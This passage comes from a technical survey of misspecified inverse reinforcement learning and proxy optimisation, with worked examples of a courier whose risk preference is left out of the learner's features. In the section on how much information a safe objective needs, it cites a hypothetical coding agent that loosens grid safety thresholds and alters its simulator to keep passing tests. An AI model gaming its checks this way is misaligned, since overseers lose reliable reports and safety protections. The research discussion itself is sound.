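If $A$ only drops features, $\sigma(A)=1$. If it also records the remaining features at a tenth of their true scale, $\sigma(A)=0.1$, and a mismatch measured in the learner's units is ten times as large in the true units. Rescaling does not change the teaching risk. More demonstrations and a closer match shrink the first term of the bound but do not affect the second.

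The second term vanishes when the learner's features can express the true utility. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in this case, the quality of the match alone limits the loss for every test reward in the learner's class. Checking that the true reward belongs to the class is generally impossible without privileged information, as *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) notes. That paper's method learns the features along with the policy in the hope of covering the expert's reward.

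The bound does not depend on the learner's fitted weights. At a correlation of 0.9, the courier's fitted speed weight had the wrong sign and a directional error of 117°, too large for the sine limit on regret to apply. The fitted policy still matched the average speed, so its loss was at most the product of the teaching risk, the distance between the two policies' feature expectations, and the length of the true weights. The bound would not apply to an assistant that instead used the weight of −0.4 to look for the slowest route in the city.

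Abbeel and Ng stated another limit in 2004. The true reward can be written as $u\cdot\phi_1(s)+\delta(s)$, where $u$ is any set of weights on the listed features and $\delta(s)$ is what the weighted features miss in state $s$. Abbeel and Ng's learner falls short of the expert by at most a constant times the largest $|\delta(s)|$. When the learner exactly matches the expert's discounted feature totals, the terms in $u$ cancel and the constant is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, because each policy's discounted total of $\delta$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest $|\delta(s)|$.

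Because $u$ can be chosen freely, this limit falls as the listed features become better at predicting the omitted one, and it reaches zero where speed determines risk. Teaching risk does not account for such relationships. But a single badly predicted state can make Abbeel and Ng's limit too loose to be useful, even if both policies avoid that state.

### A row of five cells where the best demonstration is the least safe

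Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row, whose rewards are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at each step. The true feature map has one indicator per cell, but the learner sees only the indicator for the central cell. That cell's reward is 0, so $w^*$ lies entirely in the kernel and the teaching risk is 1, the highest possible.

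The optimal policy heads right and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image heads left and alternates between the first two. Both pass through the centre equally often, so the learner cannot tell them apart. But the mirror image earns less than any other policy.

Now suppose the teacher goes to the centre and then alternates between it and the cell to its right. No policy visits the centre more, so a learner that matches the total must also keep returning there and can choose only which side to step to between visits. The values below use a discount factor of 0.9.

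| Teacher's policy | Value of the demonstration | Value of the worst policy that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between the two rightmost cells (optimal) | 6.20 | −6.20 |
| Alternates between the centre and the cell to its right | 2.09 | −2.09 |

The worse demonstrator is therefore safer, as in the back lane example. The loss here can also come close to its upper limit, which is the teaching risk times the distance between the two policies' feature expectations. On this reward scale the limit is 13.1, and a learner that copies the optimal policy's mirror image loses 12.4.

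However, the advantage exists only in the worst case. A maximum-entropy learner chooses the most random policy that matches the demonstration on its feature. Because that single feature is symmetric, the learner would treat left and right alike and earn 0 on average after either demonstration.

Seeing more cells can eliminate the performance loss before the teaching risk reaches zero. If the learner sees every cell except the rightmost, the teaching risk is still 0.63. But the discounted totals for all five cells always add up to 10, so a learner that exactly matches the teacher's totals for the four cells it sees also matches the fifth and loses no performance.

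Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues found a similar effect with a different cause in *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019). Their learners saw every feature in the true reward but also wanted to avoid certain cells. A learner that avoided cells near the most valuable objects earned an average reward of 0.01 after demonstrations of the optimal policy, and 7.20 after demonstrations that took its aversions into account. The latter demonstrations steered it towards slightly less valuable objects that it was willing to collect. A learner with no aversions earned about 8 with either kind of demonstration.

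*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) builds the restriction into the teacher's own training. The teacher observes more than the student. In a maze, for example, it sees all the neighbouring cells while the student sees only three cells ahead. The teacher is trained on a shared representation meant to keep only what the student can also recover, so that it learns behaviour the student can reproduce. This narrowed the gap between teacher and student in several simulated environments. *RAIL* addresses information missing from the student's observations when it acts, whereas Haug and colleagues study information missing from its utility function.

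### How an optimal demonstrator looks to the learner

Teaching risk also says how close the learner's weights can come to the truth. Any utility the learner can express has the form $w_L\cdot A\phi(s)=(A^\top w_L)\cdot\phi(s)$, and the vector $A^\top w_L$ is always at right angles to the kernel. The nearest such direction to $w^*=p+q$ is that of $q$, which has length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The smallest possible directional error $\theta_{\min}$ therefore satisfies

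$$\cos\theta_{\min}=\sqrt{1-\rho^2},\qquad \sin\theta_{\min}=\rho .$$

For the courier with only speed recorded, $\rho=0.89$ and the smallest angle is 63°. The fit achieves this angle when speed and risk are uncorrelated. By the sine limit, a learner that found the direction $q$ and optimised it would lose at most $\rho$ times the diameter, the same limit that Theorem 1 gives for an exact match.

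Haug and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that if the teaching risk is positive, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every utility the learner can express with its features, except the trivial one that rates all policies equally. This result assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations is a solid region with a smooth boundary.

This is because the optimal policy sits at the boundary point farthest in the direction $w^*$, and a smooth boundary has only one outward perpendicular direction at each point. Only weights in the direction $w^*$ therefore make that policy optimal, and a learner with positive teaching risk cannot express them.

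Suppose the achievable pairs of speed and safety fill a disc of radius 1, and the true weights point 63° away from the speed axis. The best policy is the point on the rim at 63°, where speed is 0.45. If a learner records only speed, the courier seems to be making a mistake whether the learner assumes a liking or a dislike of speed, because speeds up to 1 and down to −1 are possible.

The smoothness assumption fails in the finite problems that Haug and colleagues define. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) shows that, in tasks with a fixed number of steps, the expected feature totals form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, and that deterministic policies reach its corners. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves the corresponding result for how often policies visit each state and action, where deterministic policies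 produce all the corners. At a corner, a range of weights makes the same policy optimal.

An omission can therefore go undetected even when the teaching risk is positive. Suppose the log for the three routes records only one score, the sum of speed and safety. The teaching risk is 0.48, because the learner cannot tell how the courier weighs speed against safety. But the ring road scores 16 and the other two routes score 10, so the courier's choice looks optimal. A learner that matches the score of 16 must also take the ring road, so it loses nothing, although the bound (the teaching risk times the diameter) allows a loss of up to 6.8.

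Theorem 2 limits how bad a truly optimal policy can look. There is some weight vector $w_L$ of length one in the learner's features for which

$$\max_{\mu}\,w_L\cdot A\mu-w_L\cdot A\mu(\pi^*)\;\le\;\operatorname{diam}\mu(\Pi)\cdot\|A\|\cdot\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ stretches any vector. The proof starts from the fact that no policy beats $\pi^*$ under $w^*=p+q$. A policy can therefore beat $\pi^*$ under $q$ only by as much as it loses under $p$, which is at most $\rho$ times the diameter. Rescaling to the learner's units then gives the other factors.

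The last factor is the tangent of the smallest angle. No policy can look more than $\|A\|$ times the diameter short of optimal, so the theorem is informative only when the angle is below 45°, or $\rho<0.71$. Even then, the bound can be loose. In the disc example with a teaching risk of 0.1, the best policy looks only 0.005 short of optimal, while the bound is 0.20.

### Tests with random feature maps

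To see how teaching risk relates to actual losses, Haug and colleagues used grids of 20 by 20 cells, grouped into 100 blocks of four. Each block had its own feature, and they drew the 100 true weights at random. For every number of learner features from 1 to 100, they generated five random matrices $A$ and had each learner imitate an optimal policy. They repeated this for discount factors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

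The learners used the projection method, a simpler version of Abbeel and Ng's procedure. It keeps a point in feature space and updates it each round, instead of solving for the weights with the widest margin. Each update moves the point along the line towards the newest policy's feature expectations, stopping where the line is closest to the expert's feature expectations. The next weight vector runs from the updated point to the expert's feature expectations.

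Learners with a lower teaching risk performed more consistently, which fits with teaching risk setting an upper bound on the performance gap. But many learners with a fairly high teaching risk also performed well, with little variation, and Haug and colleagues call the bound "overly conservative in general".

A rough calculation shows why. If the random matrices favour no particular direction, $\rho^2$ equals, on average, the fraction of dimensions the learner lacks. A learner with 50 of the 100 dimensions has a teaching risk of about 0.71, and one with 75 has a risk of about 0.5. Suppose the true weights are normal draws rescaled to length one. The best block gives a reward of about 0.25 per step and the worst about −0.25. Ignoring travel time, the gap between the best and worst policies is therefore about 0.5 per step, while the diameter is $\sqrt2$ per step. The bound exceeds the largest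 possible loss once $\rho$ passes about 0.35, which happens when the learner lacks about an eighth of the dimensions.

The bound also assumes that the learner's error points in the most harmful direction available. If the kernel has 50 dimensions and the error is equally likely to point in any direction within it, the typical loss is about a seventh ($1/\sqrt{50}$) of the bound for an error of that length.

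Less discounting made it easier to do well with a high teaching risk. Haug and colleagues explain that an agent that discounts heavily must reach good cells quickly, so it needs to know where they are. With little discounting, knowing about one good region is enough, even if it is far away. However, the diameter grows as discounting weakens, so the absolute bound grows too, even though doing well becomes easier.

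### Choosing which feature to teach

Better demonstrations cannot make up for a reward function the learner cannot represent. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) tested this in a driving simulator in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The teacher's reward was +1 for driving in a lane reserved for shared cars, but −5 if police were there. The learner had one feature for the lane and another for the police, but a weighted sum of the two cannot represent a penalty specific to the combination.

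The learner made no progress on that task, whether the teacher chose demonstrations at random or chose those where the learner's performance differed most from the teacher's. The second teacher got worse results overall because it kept choosing demonstrations of the task the learner could not learn. The learner could learn the task when Kamalaruban and colleagues gave it a reward function with a squared term.

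Haug and colleagues therefore let the teacher add features as well as demonstrate, for example by installing another sensor on a car. If the teacher could add any feature, it would add $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, the true utility, and reduce the teaching risk to zero at once. To rule this out, they restrict the teacher to a fixed set of teachable features. Their algorithm, TRGreedy, has a budget of rounds and works as follows.

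1. Compare the true values of the teacher's and the learner's policies, and stop if they differ by no more than a chosen threshold.
2. Otherwise, find the teachable feature that would reduce the teaching risk the most, and add it to the learner's list.
3. Have the learner train a new policy that matches the teacher's totals on the longer list, and return to step 1.

Adding a feature $f$ lowers $\rho^2$ by $(w^*\cdot g)^2$, where $g$ is the unit vector along the part of $f$ that lies in the kernel. If the learner lacks some features and the teacher can add them one at a time, TRGreedy adds them in order of absolute weight. In a 10-by-10 grid with a few very good blocks, a few obstacles and rewards near zero elsewhere, TRGreedy first chose one of two good blocks or one of two obstacles in most of 100 runs.

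Haug and colleagues ran their main comparison on 100 random 20-by-20 grids, each with 70 random teachable features and a discount factor of 0.9. They scored each learner by where its policy's true value fell between those of the worst and best policies.

| Rule for choosing the next feature | What the teacher must know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | Clearly the worst of the three |
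| TRGreedy | True weights and the kernel of $A$ | Close behind the performance-greedy rule |
| Performance-greedy | True weights and the learner's algorithm | Slightly the best, but very slow |

The performance-greedy rule simulates a round of learning for every remaining feature and adds the one that gives the best result. The rule's advantage may disappear if the real learner uses a different algorithm from the simulated one, because two learners can match the same totals and still perform very differently. TRGreedy avoids that problem but ignores how features are related in the environment. For example, if speed determines risk, adding risk as a feature to the courier's list would lower the teaching risk from 0.89 to zero without changing the learner's behaviour.

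A conference reviewer of Haug and colleagues' paper asked how anyone could compute the teaching risk in practice, since it requires the true weights and people usually use inverse reinforcement learning because they don't know those weights. A teacher who can state the utility can compute it, but a learner with only a log of behaviour can't. Benac and colleagues use behaviour alone to estimate a related quantity, the smallest amount of missing information that would make the recorded decisions look optimal. To do this, they have to assume that the decision-makers were close to optimal.

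## Using the learned utility in new conditions, or optimising it hard

An omitted factor undermines the expectation that fitted weights will stay the same in new contexts. Its correlation with the listed features can change from city to city, and the fitted weights can change with it, even though the courier's tastes stay the same. Researchers in the 1970s and 80s had this expectation of travel-choice models, according to *An Early Stopping Bayesian Data Assimilation Approach for Mixed-Logit Estimation* (2021). Richards and Ben-Akiva argued in 1975 that a truly behavioural model should predict for other places and populations without any adjustment.

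### The courier in another city

In the example with a very large set of routes, the courier's true weights were 0.5 on speed and −1 on risk. Where speed and risk had a correlation of 0.9, the fitted speed weight was −0.4. Suppose someone uses that weight to predict the same courier's routes in a city where the correlation is $r'$. The true utility minus the fitted one is 0.9 times speed minus risk, and the prediction error is half the variance of this difference:

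$$D=\tfrac12\,(0.9^2+1-2\times0.9\,r')=0.905-0.9\,r'.$$

The table compares this model with three others. All figures are in nats per trip.

| Correlation in the city of use | Fitted at 0.9 (weight −0.4) | Fitted at 0 (weight 0.5) | No preferences | Refitted on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.095 |
| 0 | 0.905 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| −0.9 | 1.715 | 0.5 | 1.075 | 0.095 |

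The model that predicted best in its own city does worse in the other two than assuming the courier has no preferences. This happens in any city where the correlation is below 0.7, so the new city does not have to be drastically different. Testing the model on held-out trips from the first city would not reveal this problem.

For a model fitted at correlation $r$ and used at $r'$, the error splits into two parts:

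$$D=\tfrac12(1-r'^2)+\tfrac12(r-r')^2 .$$

The first part would remain even after refitting in the new city, and the second is the cost of keeping the old weight.

The model fitted on uncorrelated roads has the correct speed weight, so its utility is wrong only by the missing risk term. That term has a variance of one in every city, so the error is always 0.5. Where the correlation exceeds 0.25, this model also predicts worse than assuming the courier has no preferences, because it predicts that the courier will seek out fast roads even though their danger largely or wholly cancels their appeal.

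Acting on the old weight is also harmful. Relative to random choice, the courier's utility from an assistant that follows the fitted policy is 0.16 in the original city, −0.2 in the uncorrelated city and −0.56 at a correlation of −0.9. In the last two cases, the courier would be better off with an assistant that picked routes at random. The assistant also no longer matches the courier's average speed, since in the uncorrelated city the courier would average 0.5 and the assistant averages −0.4. The teaching risk bound therefore has to allow for this mismatch as well as for the missing feature.

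### Transfer with a complete feature list

A complete feature list does not guarantee transfer either, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour in one environment. Earlier work had shown that experts' policies in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant, if the learner knows those policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can fail badly when the learner knows the policies only approximately.

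Their counterexample has two states, and the expert earns a reward only in the second. In the first environment, the expert's actions don't affect where it goes, so it behaves the same whether it likes or dislikes the second state. In the second environment, one action has a very slight effect, which is enough to satisfy the earlier condition, but both experts still look almost optimal under the reversed reward. In a third environment, an agent that has learned the reversed reward tends to leave the rewarding state even though it can choose to stay.

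Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use principal angles to measure how different two environments are. In each environment, the reward changes that do not affect behaviour form a subspace, and the principal angles describe how closely the two subspaces line up. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. The first angle is always zero here, because adding a constant to every reward does not affect behaviour in any environment. If the second angle, $\theta_2$, is small, the subspaces also nearly share a second direction, so there is another reward change that has little or no effect on behaviour in either environment.

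Suppose that each of two experts looks at most $\hat\varepsilon$ short of optimal under the learned reward. Then in any environment with the same states and actions, the regret from using that reward is at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the experts' randomness and on the task. The proof first shows that the learned reward is close to the true one in each environment, apart from the changes hidden there. Trigonometry then limits how far apart the rewards can be when both conditions hold. Reducing the angle from 60° to 6° makes the bound about 90 times as large. With only one expert, the reward still transfers approximately to environments whose hidden directions are close to those of the original.

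The guarantee is for the worst case, and its constants can be enormous. With the usual entropy bonus for randomness, two of its factors grow exponentially with the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. For a discount factor of 0.9, two actions and rewards no larger than the strength of the bonus, the product of those two factors is about $2\times10^{12}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour still saw the pattern in practice. They learned rewards from experts on two grids, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and tested them on a grid with a south wind and on one with rearranged controls. The learned rewards transferred better when stronger winds made the two training grids more different.

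### Choosing which environments to learn from

Villin and colleagues' method for choosing environments first cycles through all of them to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each demonstration in the environment that would add the most information about poorly known parts of the reward.

They tested this in random tasks with 20 states and five actions. The learner had ten training environments and 100 demonstrations. They then measured the largest regret over 1,000 new environments. In one kind of training set, all pairs of environments differed about equally, while in the other, some pairs were similar and others very different.

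| Method | Largest regret × 100, evenly varied set | Largest regret × 100, unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most informative environment from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycle first, then choose | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycle throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learn a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the expert's actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Learning a reward in only one environment transferred worse than copying the expert's actions. In the evenly varied set, most of the improvement came from varying the environment, and choosing environments carefully added little. In the unevenly varied set, the choice of environment mattered much more, and cycling through the environments was barely better than copying. In a separate test with mazes, the method often chose mazes that had no solution. The expert couldn't reach any goal in these mazes and wandered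 at random, which showed that the reward was the same in every square it could reach.

Villin and colleagues also prove that regret in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks with more demonstrations. The other comes from components of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but not in any training environment, so more demonstrations in the training environments cannot reduce it.

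### What variety can do about an omitted factor

When the feature list is complete, adding the right environment can remove that second part of the regret, but it cannot remove the part due to accident risk if the learner has no weight for risk. Both papers extend their guarantees to slightly suboptimal experts by adding an error term. One could therefore treat the courier as an imperfect maximiser of speed, but the guarantee would cover only the utility that comes from speed.

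Comparing varied environments can still reveal that a feature is missing. Separate fits in cities where the correlation between speed and danger is 0.9, 0 and −0.9 give speed weights of −0.4, 0.5 and 1.4. If the feature list were complete, the three estimates would agree apart from sampling error, which would be only about 0.1 after 100 trips in each city. If a courier chose more carelessly in one city, the weights there would be smaller but keep their signs. But if fast roads were equally dangerous everywhere, the fits would agree and would not reveal the missing feature.

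Pooling the logs hides the disagreement between cities. With equal numbers of trips from each city, the pooled weight is 0.5 minus the average correlation. For these three cities it equals the true weight, 0.5, but only because their correlations average to zero. If two cities had correlations of 0.9 and the third had a correlation of 0, the pooled weight would be −0.1.

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) uses such disagreements to try to remove spurious features, which go with expert behaviour in the data but mislead once conditions change. The method keeps demonstrations from different sources separate and penalises rewards whose relationship to expert behaviour changes from one source to another. In simulated tasks with altered dynamics, policies trained on the resulting rewards performed better. For the courier,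 though, this kind of penalty would count against speed, because the relationship between speed and choice differs from city to city. The courier does like speed, and the relationship differs only because risk is missing from the features.

### Choosing more decisively

So far, the assistant has chosen with as much randomness as the fitted model. If we multiply its weight by $k > 1$, it chooses less randomly, favouring routes with higher learned utility. In the Gaussian example, the average features of its routes are also multiplied by $k$. The courier's utility, relative to random choice, is then $0.16k$ in the original city, $-0.2k$ in the uncorrelated city and $-0.56k$ at a correlation of −0.9.

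In the original city, greater pressure never lowers utility. The utility gained is $k$ times the fitted weight times the courier's own average speed. Fitting sets the weight equal to that average, so the gain is $k\,\hat w_{\text{speed}}^2$, which cannot be negative.

This result assumes that the correlation holds even among the most extreme routes, and that the assistant only chooses among existing options. A more capable assistant might create new options. For example, if it also managed the budget for the courier's van, it could spend less on brakes and more on the engine. Spending more on speed would then leave less money for safety, regardless of how the two are correlated on the city's roads.

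### Shared resources and unlisted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this kind of competition in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world consists of $L$ attributes, such as the van's speed and safety. A person's utility $U$ and a cost function $C$ both rise with every attribute, and only states with $C(s)\le0$ are feasible. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives a machine a proxy, a stand-in utility function that rises with each of $J<L$ attributes and ignores the rest. The machine then changes the state step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

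The paper's first theorem is that if this process converges, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could increase the proxy by lowering an unlisted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a listed one.

In their example, the owner of a website that ranks content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the website starts at (3, 3, 5, 5), and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality.

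| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the machine uses the spare resources first, true utility rises to its highest possible value and then falls below its starting point, while the proxy rises throughout. Someone who watched only the first stage would conclude that the proxy worked well.

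An unlisted attribute at its minimum does not always cause a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that, provided an unlisted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level if and only if one condition holds. For every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and reach that level must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, and show that the condition holds if, among other things, every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows.

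### Testing the compactness condition

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because an attribute's minimum may not be very low. In one of Neth's examples, utility is $x+y$, the constraint is $2^x+2^y\le20$, neither attribute can be negative, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Optimising the proxy ends near (4.25, 0). Starting from (2, 2), this raises utility from 4 to 4.25, even though the condition holds. Starting from (3, 3), it lowers utility from 6 to 4.25.

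The theorem's condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value. An incomplete proxy can still do serious harm when utility has such a limit.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every state with the highest feasible utility has some unlisted attribute above its minimum, so maximising the proxy cannot achieve the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, some unlisted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves the person worse off than doing nothing.

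Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The website example does not satisfy it, since a state with no diversity and 5.8 of every other attribute has a utility of 17.3, more than the initial 16. Optimising the two-attribute proxy still reduces utility to 14.1, because it sacrifices two attributes at once.

Leaving out an attribute can also do no harm. In another of Neth's examples, $x$ and $y$ use equal amounts of a shared resource, but $y$ is worth twice as much. Optimising a proxy that omits $x$ puts all of the resource into $y$, which is the right decision.

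*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that listing every attribute doesn't remove the danger. It considers proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. For any feasible state in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing, some proxy of this kind has its maximum exactly there, however little the person values that state. In the website example, one such state has 10 units of revenue and none of anything else, and is worth 10, less than the 14.1 that results from omitting two attributes. But Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, not that anyone is likely to learn one. With an incomplete list, by contrast, optimising any proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model drives the unlisted attributes to their minimum if the process converges.

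### Holding the rest still, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to keep every unlisted attribute at its current value. If the proxy correctly values the listed attributes under that restriction, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This remedy is hard to apply because it requires protecting attributes that nobody has listed.

The second remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This does not help with a machine that would destroy a large amount of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one, and the safest response to such a machine is to switch it off immediately. If the machine wastes nothing, the person can do better by listing the attributes with the highest sensitivities, because small improvements in the proxy then increase true utility. On the website, sensitivity is one divided by twice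 the attribute's value, so the person should start by listing revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop.

Combining the remedies leads to the best feasible state. At each step the proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds all the others still. Neth points out that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and people usually resort to proxies because they can't do that. Neth's more modest alternative is to stop optimising when utility starts to fall. This requires only a sense of whether utility is rising or falling, and a machine that lets people switch it off. Stopping then doesn't guarantee any improvement, since utility may fall from the first step.

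### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) drop the attributes and ask how much a designer must communicate about the true reward. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximises a proxy for that reward. The proxy depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

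They compare the agent with two baselines. One is the value $V_0$ of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the reward, such as having a robot fall over and lie still. The other is the value of expertly maximising a reward unrelated to the true one. They expect this value to be far lower than $V_0$, because a capable agent could rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these baselines.

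To reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,b\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $b$ is the value of maximising an unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation, and the divergence is between two coin flips with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $b$. The number $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The divergence roughly measures the information needed to identify a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because that outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to supply many alternatives.

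Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and receives rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designer could forbid both changes, but not every other possible failure.

They suggest that fully describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula includes only the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $b=0.001$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Reducing $b$ to $10^{-100}$ raises the bound to only about 20 megabytes. It becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily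 rare or particular outcomes are much harder to attain.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is good provides no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes into known clusters within which rewards are equal. They argue that $p$ would stay small because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But $p$ can be much larger if attainability varies independently within clusters. With 1,000 outcomes in a cluster, each attainable with probability 0.001, the agent can reach at least one with probability 63%, so $1/p$ falls from 1,000 to 1.6. The theorem further assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain, which is doubtful for people whose tastes developed around things they could get.

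Limiting the agent's optimisation can make even a poor proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure do better than $V_0$, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof does not show how to find the right level. They note that developers limit pressure in practice by keeping a trained policy close to an earlier one or by stopping training early.

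A utility that is linear in a short list of features violates the independence assumption completely, because a few weights determine the reward of every outcome. If the 22 features in the taxi study were a complete list, 22 weights of 32 bits each would specify the whole utility function in 704 bits. If the list left out accident risk, someone would have to supply the risk of each road separately, which would take 40 kilobytes for a city with 10,000 roads at 32 bits each.

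## What the theory of misspecified inverse reinforcement learning finds tolerable

A learner can have a wrong feature list, a wrong behavioural model or both. Most general theorems about misspecified inverse reinforcement learning cover only a wrong behavioural model, and they assume the learner can represent the true reward. That assumption is false if the courier dislikes accidents and the learner has no feature for risk.

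We can use the theorems if we treat the courier's liking for speed as the true reward and the avoidance of dangerous roads as a bias in how the courier acts on it. The courier then chooses a route with probability proportional to $\exp(w_1\cdot\phi_1+w_2\cdot\phi_2)$, with the same $w_2$ whatever $w_1$ is, while the learner assumes $\exp(w_1\cdot\phi_1)$. The "true reward" $w_1\cdot\phi_1$ is in the learner's set, and only the behavioural model is wrong. But this description treats a real preference as a mistake, so any guarantee covers only the listed part of the courier's utility.

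### A tiny bias that can mislead completely

Hong and colleagues proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The discouraging theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions and holds for any assumed behavioural model and any finite record of actions. However small a divergence from the model we allow, some demonstrator stays within it in every state and for every reward, yet makes the inference fail badly. Each recorded action is this demonstrator's most likely one, but the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidates.

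In their illustration, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1. It has an unknown parameter, also between 0 and 1, and prefers low numbers if the parameter is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. A Boltzmann-rational learner that sees the agent pick 0.99 infers a parameter near 1. But suppose agents with a parameter below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model implies to pick a number in an interval a trillionth wide around 0.99. They still land in it less than once in a thousand choices, and their behaviour is only about 0.01 nats from the model. To someone who knew about this quirk, the choice of 0.99 would be overwhelming evidence of a parameter near 0.

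Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that were recorded. The example also depends on a short record. If the record contained thousands of the agent's choices, nearly all of them would follow the assumed model, and the estimate would move close to the truth.

### When the weight error stays in proportion

The encouraging theorem requires the policies to be strongly log-concave in the weights. This means that minus the log-probability of any action, as a function of the weights, curves upwards at a rate of at least $c$ in every direction. If the true weights are also identifiable, then

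$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w-w^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s;w^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s;w^*)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the agent's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

With unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound. Let $D(v)$ be the divergence from the agent to the model with weights $v$. It differs from the average loss that the learner minimises only by a constant. At $\hat w$ its slope is zero, and it curves upwards at a rate of at least $c$, so

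$$\frac{c}{2}\,\|\hat w-w^*\|^2\;\le\;D(w^*)-D(\hat w)\;\le\;D(w^*).$$

This argument needs the curvature only on average over the states, and only for the learner's model.

In the courier example with a very large set of routes, the true weights are 0.5 on speed and −1 on risk, and the curvature is the variance of speed, which is one. At the true speed weight, the model omits only the risk term, so $D(w^*)$ is 0.5 nats in every city. The bound therefore limits the squared error in the speed weight to 1. The actual error depends on the correlation between speed and risk.

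| Correlation | Fitted speed weight | Half the squared weight error | Prediction error left after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.405 | 0.095 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to 0.5 in every row. Fitting removes part of the prediction error, and in this example the amount removed equals half the squared weight error. The theorem uses the divergence at the true weights, which nobody can compute without knowing those weights. A score on held-out trips instead reflects the divergence at the fitted weights.

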